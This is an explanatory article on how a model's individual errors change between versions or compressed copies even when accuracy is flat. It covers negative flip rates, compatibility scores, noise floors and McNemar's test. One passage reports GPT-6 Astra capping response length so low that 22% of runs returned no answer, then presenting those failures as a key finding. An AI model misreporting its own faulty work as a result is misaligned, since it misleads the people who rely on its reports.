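# Measuring how a model's errors change between versions when accuracy stays the same

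## What an accuracy score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which developers and outside researchers use to compare AI models. The usual result is a single number, the model's accuracy, which is the share of questions it answered correctly. People look at this number first to see whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, and sometimes the accuracy hardly changes.

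Two versions of a model with the same accuracy can fail on different questions. Their errors can also differ in how much damage they do, how confident the model is when it makes them, and how easily a reader can catch them. Researchers have built separate measures for these differences. Some of the methods began with image classifiers, but most of the recent evidence concerns language models.

The differences matter most to people who have built something on a model. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that vendors of commercial language models retire old versions on a published schedule, and a business whose software uses one must move to the successor or lose access. Such a business cares less about the successor's average accuracy than about whether its own requests still get correct answers.

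### From many answers to one number

To measure a model's accuracy, a script sends it a set of items (questions or tasks). Each response may include several paragraphs of reasoning, so a second program looks for the final answer, often on the last line, where the model was instructed to put it. The program records a 1 if this answer matches the reference answer and a 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the number of 1s divided by the number of items.

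A response can score 0 for quite different reasons. Xu and Wu sorted every response they collected into six categories: correct, wrong, unreadable format, refusal, a response that broke off early, and technical error. They counted unreadable answers as failures because a reply that software cannot parse is as useless to it as a wrong one. That choice is reasonable, but it can determine the result. On IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions, they ran each prompt 50 times on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 50 times on its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of wrong responses barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534 out of 15,000, but format failures rose from 771 to 1,352. Accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points under the strict scoring rule and by 0.04 points under a looser rule that does not penalize surface formatting. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol got worse at this benchmark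 therefore depends on how much formatting matters to the user.

A model can also score 0 because its response was cut off. Evaluators usually cap the length of a response, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a long chain of reasoning may hit the cap before it reaches an answer. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), a DeepSeek model hit the cap before answering in five of 300 attempts at mathematics problems when the cap was 2,048 tokens, and never when it was 8,192. A Qwen model hit the cap on mathematics problems substantially more often. Raising the cap might fix such a failure, but it would do little for a model that finished its reasoning and got the problem wrong.

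The filter, the program that extracts the final answer from a model's response, can affect accuracy more than the model does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored one model's responses to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, changing only this filter. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was one model on one task, and few filters can differ so much, but anyone comparing two versions should first make sure that the same filter was used for both.

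### Two versions with 800 right answers each

Suppose the scoring is sound. An old version and a new version of a model each answer the same 1,000 questions once, and each gets 800 right. Both have an accuracy of 80%. Lining up their answers question by question gives this table:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| **Old version wrong** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
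| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Both versions answer the same 720 questions correctly and fail on the same 120. On another 80, the old version was right and the new one is wrong. Researchers call these negative flips, and the negative flip rate is based on their count. The remaining 80 are positive flips, which the old version got wrong and the new one gets right.

Both versions answer the same 720 questions correctly, and each also gets 80 right that the other gets wrong. The shared 720 cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other, so the change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips. With both totals fixed at 800, there could be any number of negative flips from 0 to 200, as long as there were equally many positive ones. With 0, the two versions succeed on exactly the same questions, while with 200, the new version fails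 a quarter of the questions the old one got right and gains the same number elsewhere. Both versions would score 80% in either case, so reconstructing the table requires the item-level results, which record the questions each version got right.

Exact ties of this kind do occur. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between an original model and a compressed copy, which stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware. A compressed copy is not a new version in the usual sense, but it can be compared with the original in the same way. In 145 cases the two models had identical accuracy, and in 128 of those they answered different sets of questions correctly. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question test in one subject, the copy lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. Singh acknowledges that exact ties are more likely on small tests. In the median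 tie, about 7% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, compared with 16% in the table above.

Evidence from real upgrades is consistent with this. Xu and Wu made nine pairwise comparisons of three OpenAI models across three benchmarks. In every comparison, the newer model clearly improved on some questions and clearly got worse on others, whether its overall accuracy rose or fell.

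### Why a model can answer the same question differently

The same version can give different answers to a question on different runs, but the table treats each question as one that a version either can or cannot answer. A model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A different pick early in the response can lead to a different answer.

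A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software takes the top one. Xu and Wu cite an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues in which ChatGPT, given identical requests for code at temperature zero, still produced programs that differed in meaning. The causes they list include unannounced updates by the vendor, arithmetic rounding that can decide a near tie between two tokens, and the routing inside models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The GPT models that Xu and Wu tested do not accept a temperature setting, so users could not use it to reduce the randomness.

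Pass probability, the chance that a model answers a question correctly on one try, is a sensible measure of how reliably the model answers that question. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they ask the question many times and use the share of correct answers as an estimate. A model that is right in 35 of 50 tries has an estimated pass probability of 0.7.

The expected accuracy of a single run is the average of the pass probabilities over all the items, and very different sets of probabilities can have the same average. A model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions might always answer the same 800 correctly and always miss the other 200, or it might have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Users could learn which questions to avoid with the first model, but not with the second, because it would fail on different questions each run. Asking the second model the same question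 several times and taking the most common answer would help. If an evaluator ran the second model twice without updating it, there would still be flips in both directions. Statistical tests are needed to separate these flips from the effects of an update.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3, a small model from Meta, 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions ten times each. It was wrong every time on 906 questions, right every time on 524, and inconsistent on the other 570. Ten tries give a fairly rough measure, since a model with a pass probability of 0.95 on a question will get it right ten times in a row about 60% of the time. The model's pass probability was therefore probably below 1 on some of the 524. Larger models may have a different mix.

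Cacioli notes that a two-point gain could come from a slight improvement on every question, a large improvement on a few, or improvements on some questions that outweigh losses on others. If the score is unchanged, either the pass probabilities all stayed the same, or some rose and others fell by the same total amount.

A pass probability also depends on how the question is worded. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording the questions typically changed a model's average accuracy by 0 to 5%, and never by more than 7.3%, even though many individual answers changed. A user who words a request differently from the benchmark is in effect asking a slightly different question.

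### What an equal score leaves open

Someone who has to decide between the two versions with 800 right answers each would want to know a good deal more:

- Which questions does the new version fail? Its 80 new failures might be scattered across every subject, or most of them might be about tax law.
- Does it fail those questions every time, or only on some tries?
- Do the two versions fail alike? They share 120 failures here, and on those they may give the same wrong answer or two different ones. A company that runs both versions and compares their answers gets no warning when they make the same mistake.
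- How serious are the errors? A misspelt name and a wrong drug dose each cost one point.
- Does the model's confidence give any warning? A wrong answer marked as doubtful is one that the user can look up.
- Would a checker catch the error? By a checker researchers mean a person or program that judges an answer without seeing the reference answer, which is the position most users are in.

The answers need not favour the same version. An update could make serious errors rarer and the remaining ones more convincing.

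Models with equal scores can still differ, as a recent comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the group's own work and graded the results against a checklist of the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

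These two models come from rival companies, so they are not an old and a new version of the same model. The comparison also covers only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

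Even the checklist misses some differences between errors. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This mistake is worse than one that stops the experiment, because a hurried reader could have taken it for a real result.

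A model can also lead on an overall benchmark index but score lower on the subject a user needs it for. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software engineering part, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

### What "flat" means

When people call accuracy flat between two versions, they may mean that the difference is too small to measure or that it is too small to matter. A difference is too small to measure when the test has too few questions to distinguish a real change from luck. The new version might then be somewhat worse without the test revealing it. To say that a difference is too small to matter, an evaluator needs enough evidence to rule out any change larger than a margin chosen before looking at the results.

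Evaluators often treat a failure to find a difference as proof of equality. Singh objects that a small enough test can't detect any difference, so the weakest evaluations would produce the most reassuring reports. In one of the paper's experiments, two compressed copies of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 questions. The copies disagreed so often on individual questions that, even if their true accuracies were equal, a test would need about 2,730 questions to have a good chance of showing that they were within two points. The 1,000-question result therefore shows neither that the copies are equivalent nor that they differ. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

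Most of the public evidence that Singh gathered is inconclusive. In 78% of comparisons from a vendor's recent compressed models, and 69% of those from older copies made by volunteers, there was too little data either to detect a difference or to rule out a two-point difference. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. Many of those claims may well be true, but none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

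Two versions can tie on one test without being equally accurate. The versions in the example both got 800 questions right, but on another 1,000 questions of the same kind they might have scored 790 and 810. Even if an evaluator showed that their accuracies were practically equal, that result would describe only the average, and the new version would still fail 80 questions that the old version got right.

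The two meanings of "flat" also apply to single questions. Xu and Wu called an item "practically equivalent" when the evidence showed that its pass probability had changed by less than 20 percentage points in either direction, and "inconclusive" when the evidence showed neither that nor a clear gain or loss. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 55.7% of the IFBench prompts were practically equivalent and 24.7% were inconclusive, even with 50 tries per prompt on each model. The 20-point margin is also wide. A prompt that used to work every time and now works 19 times in 20 could count as practically equivalent, yet a business that sends it a thousand times a day would see about 50 new failures a day.

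## Counting the answers that changed

Anyone who relies on the old version of a model can start by counting the questions it answered correctly that the new version gets wrong. Each of these is called a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from Alibaba's Qwen models. When they asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the reference answer, "blue whale", but its successor, Qwen3, answered "howler monkey". The usual measures all start with the number of negative flips but divide it by different totals, so their percentages can differ widely.

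### Several percentages from one count

The two versions from the previous section each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. They are both right on 720 questions and both wrong on 120. The other 160 are 80 negative flips and 80 positive flips.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers as the share of all items that are negative flips. Here that is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) uses the same definition for language tasks. Sheng and Lu use the same name but divide by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 80 out of 800, or 10%.

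Multiplying the 10% by the old version's accuracy, 0.8, gives back the 8%. The two figures stay close as long as the old version was fairly accurate. But if it was right on only 15% of the items, a loss of 5% of all items would be a third of its right answers. The share of all items measures how often a user will run into a new failure, while the share of old successes measures how much of what the old version got right is now wrong. A reader who sees only "negative flip rate" can't tell which share a paper reports.

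*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) reports the backward trust compatibility score, which is the number of items both versions get right divided by the number the old version got right. In the example, it is 720/800, or 0.90, which is 1 minus the 10% above. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) points out that the score depends on which version counts as the old one. If the old version got 800 items right, the new one got 900 right, and 760 items were right in both, the upgrade would score 0.95 and a return to the old version would score 0.84.

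A very accurate new version gets a high compatibility score even if nearly all its errors are new. Srivastava and colleagues therefore added a second score, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. Here it is 120/200, or 0.60. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) report the share that the old version did not make, which they call negative flip impact. Here it is 80/200, or 40%.

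| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate, share of all items | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Negative flip rate, share of old successes | 80 / 800 | 10% |
| Backward trust compatibility | 720 / 800 | 0.90 |
| Negative flip impact | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Flips in both directions, share of all items | 160 / 1,000 | 16% |

These measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. Cai and colleagues trained a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, twice with different random seeds. When they scored whole sentences, the negative flip rate was 3.67% and the negative flip impact was 10.17%. When they scored single words, the flip rate fell to 1.55% but the impact rose to 18.80%. The parser makes at least one mistake in about 36% of sentences but gets about 8% of words wrong, so the word flips, though rarer, make up a larger share of the errors.

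Yan and colleagues note that a new version identical to the old one would have no negative flips. The measures are therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

### How many flips equal accuracy allows

Since the answers that both versions get right cancel out,

accuracy change = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

The change in accuracy is the share of items the new model fixed minus the share it broke, while the share of answers that flipped in either direction is the sum of the two. Because these quantities can differ, *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) reports both. Cai and colleagues give the example of a new model that gains one percentage point of accuracy. It could have fixed 6% of the items and broken 5%, so that 11% flipped.

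If both versions have accuracy *a*, the negative flip rate must lie between 0 and the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*. This is because every negative flip is a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, so the rate can't exceed the old version's accuracy or the new version's error rate. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) gives bounds of this kind for versions with different accuracies. If accuracy falls, the negative flip rate must be at least as large as the fall.

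A more informative comparison is with two versions whose errors have nothing to do with each other. The old version is right on a share *a* of the items, and the new one would fail on a share 1 − *a* of those, so the negative flip rate would be *a*(1 − *a*). At 80% accuracy this is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. (The total of positive and negative flips in the example is also 16%, but only by coincidence.)

| Accuracy of both versions | Highest possible negative flip rate | Rate if errors were independent |
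|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% |

A negative flip rate of 4% would mean that two versions behave almost alike if both are 50% accurate, but that their errors are nearly unrelated if both are 95% accurate. To compare updates at different accuracies, Yan and colleagues divide the observed rate by the rate for independent errors and call the result the relative negative flip rate. In the example, it is 8/16, or 50%.

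Real pairs of models usually fall well below 100%, since some items are hard for every model. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers they started training from. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those were negative flips, the rate was 5.2%, about 31% of what independent errors would produce.

Neither of those two classifiers was meant to improve on the other. Srivastava and colleagues got a similar result when they retrained a very simple credit-risk model on the same data with a different random order and random starting point. Accuracy averaged 70.5%, and about 22% of the second model's errors were new. A flip rate of a few percent after a real update may therefore be no more than retraining alone would cause. A raw count can't show whether the rate is higher than that, so researchers also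 use McNemar's test and repeated sampling.

### Answers scored on a scale

Evaluators usually score a summary or a translation on a scale, so they have to decide how large a drop counts as a flip. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), which is mainly about a training method that reduces flips, counts any drop. It compares summaries of chat conversations by models built on Llama 1 and Llama 2, using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The average score rose from 32.06 to 32.28, but 48.96% of the summaries scored lower than before.

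Counting every drop in score makes the new version look worse than it is. Two summaries of the same conversation rarely get exactly the same score, so if the versions are equally good, the new one will score lower about half the time. Suppose the changes in score follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Counting every drop gives a negative flip rate of 50%. Counting only drops of more than 1 point gives 42%, more than 5 points 16%, and more than 10 points 2%. The threshold should be a difference that a reader would notice. Echterhoff and colleagues also report the average size of the losses and gains, which helps distinguish many tiny drops from a few serious ones.

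*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a flip as a drop in an answer's score larger than a small positive constant, but its results also depend heavily on which model grades the answers. The study trained a model further on human preferences and had three graders compare the same two versions, before and after. A reward model, which is a program trained to predict what people prefer, scored 55.9% of the new answers lower. GPT-4 Turbo rated 39.9% of them as worse, and Llama 3 70B only 24.1%.

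Automatic scores for single translated sentences are unreliable, so *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) uses human raters to count flips in overall quality. For medical risk models, evaluators have to choose a cut-off before they can call a prediction right or wrong. With a cut-off of 50%, a sick patient whose estimated risk falls from 51% to 49% is a negative flip, but one whose risk falls from 95% to 55% is not. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* argues for a measure that needs no cut-off because it is based on how the model ranks patients.

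### Compressed models with the same accuracy

People who compress a model usually want the smaller copy to behave like the original, so flips are an obvious thing to count. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues compressed image classifiers by removing some of their internal connections. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the losses were concentrated on rare and unusual images. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counted flips in compressed language models, testing six ways of storing a model's numbers at lower precision on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

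That figure includes flips in both directions. If accuracy did not change, 13.6% would mean a negative flip rate of 6.8%, so the figure is not directly comparable to the negative flip rates that Yan and colleagues report. The figure also leaves out questions on which a model changes from one wrong answer to another. On the multiple-choice tests, including those questions would have raised the counts by 20 to 40%.

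The gains and losses balance even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer must change to the one right option to count as a gain. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities the model gives its first and second choices. Compression shifts these probabilities slightly, which is enough to swap two options whose probabilities were close. Margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often.

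In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, for instance, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. At those rates, on a test of 1,000 questions with 500 right answers, 25 right answers would become wrong and 66 wrong answers would change. About 22 of those 66 would become right if each of the other three options were equally likely. On a test with more right answers than wrong ones, losses would outnumber gains unless changed wrong answers became right more than a third of the time, which Dutta and colleagues report they typically do.

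The same explanation fits the differences between benchmarks. With one 4-bit method, 8 to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU, a fairly hard test of general knowledge, and 3 to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday reasoning. Larger models also tended to have fewer flips.

More recent work has found the same pattern in other kinds of models. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, compressed a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Its accuracy barely changed, but 265 of its 9,000 answers (about 3%) flipped. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes a measure called correctness agreement, which tracks whether a model gets the same questions right after compression. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) instead treats disagreement between compressed copies on a question as a possible warning that the answer is wrong.

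### Whether a copy with fewer flips is a better model

Dutta and colleagues argue that developers should judge a compressed model by its distance from the original as well as by its accuracy. Two measures of that distance are flips and KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. On MMLU, the two measures ranked compressed models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.981. Compressed models with many flips also wrote noticeably worse replies in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4 and the researchers. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) argues for comparing the probabilities themselves, because a count of right and wrong answers discards most of what changed.

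Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, object that distance from the original shows how much a model has changed, and a change can be an improvement. They split flips into "leapfrogs", where only the compressed copy is right, and "drops", where only the original is right. If *V* is the number of flips, *f* the fraction that are leapfrogs and *N* the number of items, then

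new score = old score + *V*(2*f* − 1)/*N*.

In the example, *f* is one half, so the 160 flips leave the score the same. If *f* were 0.6, the same 160 flips would be 96 gains and 64 losses, and accuracy would rise by 3.2 percentage points.

Researchers tested 28 compressed copies of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and following instructions. Copies with a larger KL divergence from the original tended to have lower average scores, with correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. But badly damaged copies produced most of this pattern. Among the copies closest to the originals, the ones people would seriously consider using, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

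KL divergence still correlated with the number of flips in this group (0.94 and 0.55), but it had no clear overall relationship with the fraction of flips that were improvements. On programming problems that exactly one of two Qwen copies solved, the copy that stayed closer to the original was the successful one only 42 to 49% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

This evidence has weaknesses. Nikolić and colleagues drew the boundary of the near-original group where the correlation stopped being significant, which partly guaranteed a weak correlation inside it. They also tested a group of every copy that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. That check is better, but selecting copies with similar scores also tends to weaken a correlation, and the groups contained only 18 and 22 copies. The researchers work at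 ByteShape, which produced one of the compressed models in the tests.

The results suggest that distance is useful for spotting bad copies but, at least for these two models, a poor way to choose between good ones.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Someone choosing a model for a new project has no reason to care whether it resembles the original, but someone whose software already works with the original has reason to count flips even when the scores are tied. By the formula, exactly half of the flips between two models with equal scores are losses, so a copy with twice as many flips gets wrong twice as many answers that used to be right.

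### Replacing the model that grades search results

Flips also matter when a model is one part of a larger system. For example, search engineers use language models to grade how relevant a document is to a query. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the grading instructions fixed and replaced only the model. They used two sets of instructions. UMBRELA asks the model to consider the query and the passage step by step and then give a grade. EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers a fixed list of questions about the query, and derives the grade from those ratings. Grades ran from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct if it exactly matched the human grade.

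Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini gave a regression rate of 28.0% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but that can't be right. With UMBRELA, accuracy fell from 55.80% to 35.63% on one set of queries and from 60.26% to 38.71% on another, so negative flips must make up at least 20% of all grades. But 28.0% of the old model's correct grades would be at most 17% of all grades. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all grades, which means that with UMBRELA, GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of the grades wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right. By the same conversion, the share with EXAM was between 23% and 30%.

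The fall in accuracy with UMBRELA explains most of the gap between the two prompts. Accuracy fell by about 21 points, so at least that share of grades had to change from right to wrong. The other 7 points or so of the 28.0% regression rate were offset by grades that changed from wrong to right. With EXAM, accuracy rose slightly, so none of the 11.5% was unavoidable. EXAM was also less stable than UMBRELA when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a regression rate of 11.5% against 4.8%. Yu and colleagues suggest that explicit questions steady a model whose overall judgment has shifted, but that a long procedure also gives small changes more chances to alter the grade. They did not test this explanation directly.

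Some updates changed much less. The regression rate with UMBRELA was 2.3% when moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Yu and colleagues also warn against going back to an older model to save money. The regression rate was 6.7% when moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but 21.8% when moving back. The positive flips of an upgrade become the negative flips of a downgrade, so the larger the gain in accuracy, the more the two rates differ.

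To see what had gone wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models. With UMBRELA, the most common diagnosis was that the newer model had put too much weight on one keyword or detail (31.3% of regressions). With EXAM, 18.3% of regressions had sound reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it. The researchers checked 50 of the nearly 12,000 diagnoses by hand and found them consistent with their own reading, but that is a small sample.

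They also ran the Gemini Flash models three times on one set of queries and found that accuracy varied by less than 0.1%. They take this as evidence that random variation did not cause the changes. But individual grades could still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out, leaving the average stable.

### Replacing the program that finds the documents

Many systems have a language model answer questions from documents found by a separate program, called a retriever. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a long-established retriever that matches words, with each of three newer ones based on neural networks. They counted a query as a success if at least one passage marked as relevant in the benchmark appeared among the top results. They tested three collections of questions and varied the number of top results from 1 to 50. In all 45 combinations of retriever, collection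 and number of results, the new retriever succeeded on more queries overall than BM25 but failed on some that BM25 had handled.

The loss rate depends heavily on the denominator. On Natural Questions, a set of 3,452 questions, BM25 ranked a relevant passage first for only 517. A retriever called BGE did so for 1,225 but lost 194 of BM25's 517, which is 37.5% of the old successes and 5.6% of all the questions. Across the three collections and three new retrievers, the share of old successes lost at first place ranged from 8.6% to 37.5%. The losses were smaller when a relevant passage could appear lower in the ranking. When it could appear anywhere in the top ten, a retriever called E5 gained 1,422 Natural Questions questions and lost 63 of BM25's 1,600.

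Irankhah and Arif also made small changes to BM25's settings, which shows how many flips a minor adjustment causes. With ten results, these changes lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes, compared with 63 to 97 for the new retrievers. The definition of success had a larger effect. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the new retrievers lost 1.9 to 2.4% of BM25's successes when one relevant passage was enough, and 12.3 to 17.3% when all of them had to appear. Some of the losses may not be real, because a new retriever can find a good passage that nobody has marked as relevant.

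Losing a passage does not always turn a right answer wrong. Irankhah and Arif gave the ten HotpotQA passages from each retriever to a small Qwen model and checked its answers. The answer went from right to wrong on 15 to 21% of the flipped queries. On most of the others, the model had already been wrong with BM25's passages. When it had been right with them, it became wrong in 76 of 79 cases across the three retrievers.

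Answers also changed when the retriever had not flipped. In a comparison sample of 143 queries on which both BM25 and BGE had succeeded, 9 answers went from right to wrong, perhaps because the other passages among the ten were different. If that rate held for all 6,341 such queries, about 400 answers would be lost, compared with 24 among the queries that flipped. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and the rate for E5 was much lower, at 2 in 156. Still, a count of lost passages could miss most of the answers that become wrong, so someone who replaces a retriever should count flips in the final answers too.

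## Telling real changes from chance

A count of negative flips usually compares one answer per question from each version, so it includes flips that would appear even if the model hadn't changed. Suppose a test includes 200 questions, each of which a model answers correctly half the time. If the same model takes the test twice, the chance that it answers a given question correctly and then incorrectly is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. About 50 of the 200 questions will therefore look like negative flips and about 50 others like positive flips, so accuracy will hardly change.

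A question with the same pass probability *p* in both versions shows a negative flip by chance with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This probability is highest when *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero for questions the model always or never gets right.

The results in the example, where two versions each got 800 questions right, could therefore come from a single model. Suppose it always got 640 of the 1,000 questions right, always failed 40, and had an even chance on the other 320. Two runs would on average give the same table, with 720 questions right both times, 120 wrong both times and 80 flips in each direction. An update that permanently broke 80 questions and fixed 80 others would give that table too. One answer per question from each version isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

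### How often an unchanged model flips

The noise floor is the amount of apparent change that chance alone would produce. The simplest way to measure it is to run the old version again. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues did this in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions at temperature zero. Repeating the same command flipped 1.31% of the results, 163 from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. Running the same model on different hardware or with different serving software flipped 2.4 to 2.8%.

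These flips come from rounding, which can decide a near tie between two tokens. A server processes many requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the last digits of the result. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) describes a word problem that a small Qwen model answered correctly, with 26, on three separate runs. Rane then turned on a caching feature that in theory doesn't affect the output. The new response matched the old one for the first 46% of its text, then included one extra word and ended with the answer 13.

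A swapped token has more chances to change the final answer in a long response. In the plain rerun by Kübler and colleagues, 328 of the 331 flips were on mathematics problems. A noise floor measured on short multiple-choice questions would therefore be too low for a test of long reasoning. Temperature has an even larger effect. At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of the model's results flipped from run to run on a version of MMLU-Pro (a hard general-knowledge test) that has the model write out its answers.

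One rerun is not enough to estimate the floor. Rane ran the same Qwen model three times on 3,380 questions, and the number of results that differed between two runs ranged from 25 to 62. When Rane used the two most similar runs as the floor, a pre-planned check wrongly flagged the third run as coming from a changed system. Rane recommends at least three runs, including some with the requests in a different order, because real traffic never arrives in the same order twice.

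### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test in 1947 for comparing two percentages measured on the same people or items. The exact, one-sided form that Kübler and colleagues use to look for losses in accuracy works as follows:

1. Set aside every question on which the two versions agree. In the example, this leaves 160 flips.
2. Assume that the versions are equally accurate. Each flip is then as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin.
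3. Work out how many losses to expect. For 160 tosses the average is 80, with a standard deviation of about 6.3.
4. Calculate the probability of getting at least as many losses as the test found. This is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as evidence that accuracy fell.

With 80 losses and 80 gains, the p-value is 0.53, so there is no evidence that accuracy fell. For the p-value to be below 0.05, at least 91 of the 160 flips would have to be losses, which means a drop in accuracy of 2.2 percentage points. If only 40 questions had flipped, 26 losses and 14 gains would be enough, which is a drop of 1.2 points. The test can detect smaller drops when the two versions disagree on fewer questions.

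The test is more sensitive than a comparison of two separate scores because both versions answer the same questions. Kübler and colleagues describe a typical case in which accuracy is near 50% and 10% of the questions flip. In that case, treating the two scores as independent would make the margin of error about 2.2 times too wide.

This sensitivity let them detect quite small losses. They tested Llama 3.3 70B with its key-value cache, the model's working memory of the text it has already processed, reduced to 8-bit numbers. On 20,282 questions, the model lost 453 right answers and gained 395, a fall of 0.29 points with a p-value of 0.025. This is fairly weak evidence for any one model, since they tested 13 compressed or pruned models. They also flagged a model if any of three ways of combining the benchmarks gave a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as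 15%. Their evidence for a loss of 0.79 points in the 8B model is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.00002.

McNemar's test compares only the number of losses with the number of gains. It gives no evidence of a change whether there are eight of each, 80 of each or 200 of each. When accuracy is flat, the test can't show how many questions changed, or whether any did.

### The objection to counting flips

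Dutta and colleagues had proposed flips as a way to judge compressed models. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nobody has changed the model, and that a high flip rate need not mean a loss of accuracy. They compare two 8-bit variants of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Variant | Flips, share of all questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 1.31% | 163 | 168 |
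| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.71% | 1,095 | 1,106 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 9.03% | 1,241 | 1,042 |

The last two variants have nearly the same flip rate, but only the one with the 8-bit cache lost accuracy. Rejecting any model with more than 5% flips would have ruled out both. Kübler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test whether losses outnumber gains, because there is no principled way to say how many flips an equally good model should have.

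A flip count alone can't show that a model got worse on average, but many individual answers can change while accuracy stays flat. The variant with 8-bit weights and activations turned 1,095 right answers wrong, nearly seven times as many as the plain rerun did. Its accuracy stayed flat only because it also turned 1,106 wrong answers right.

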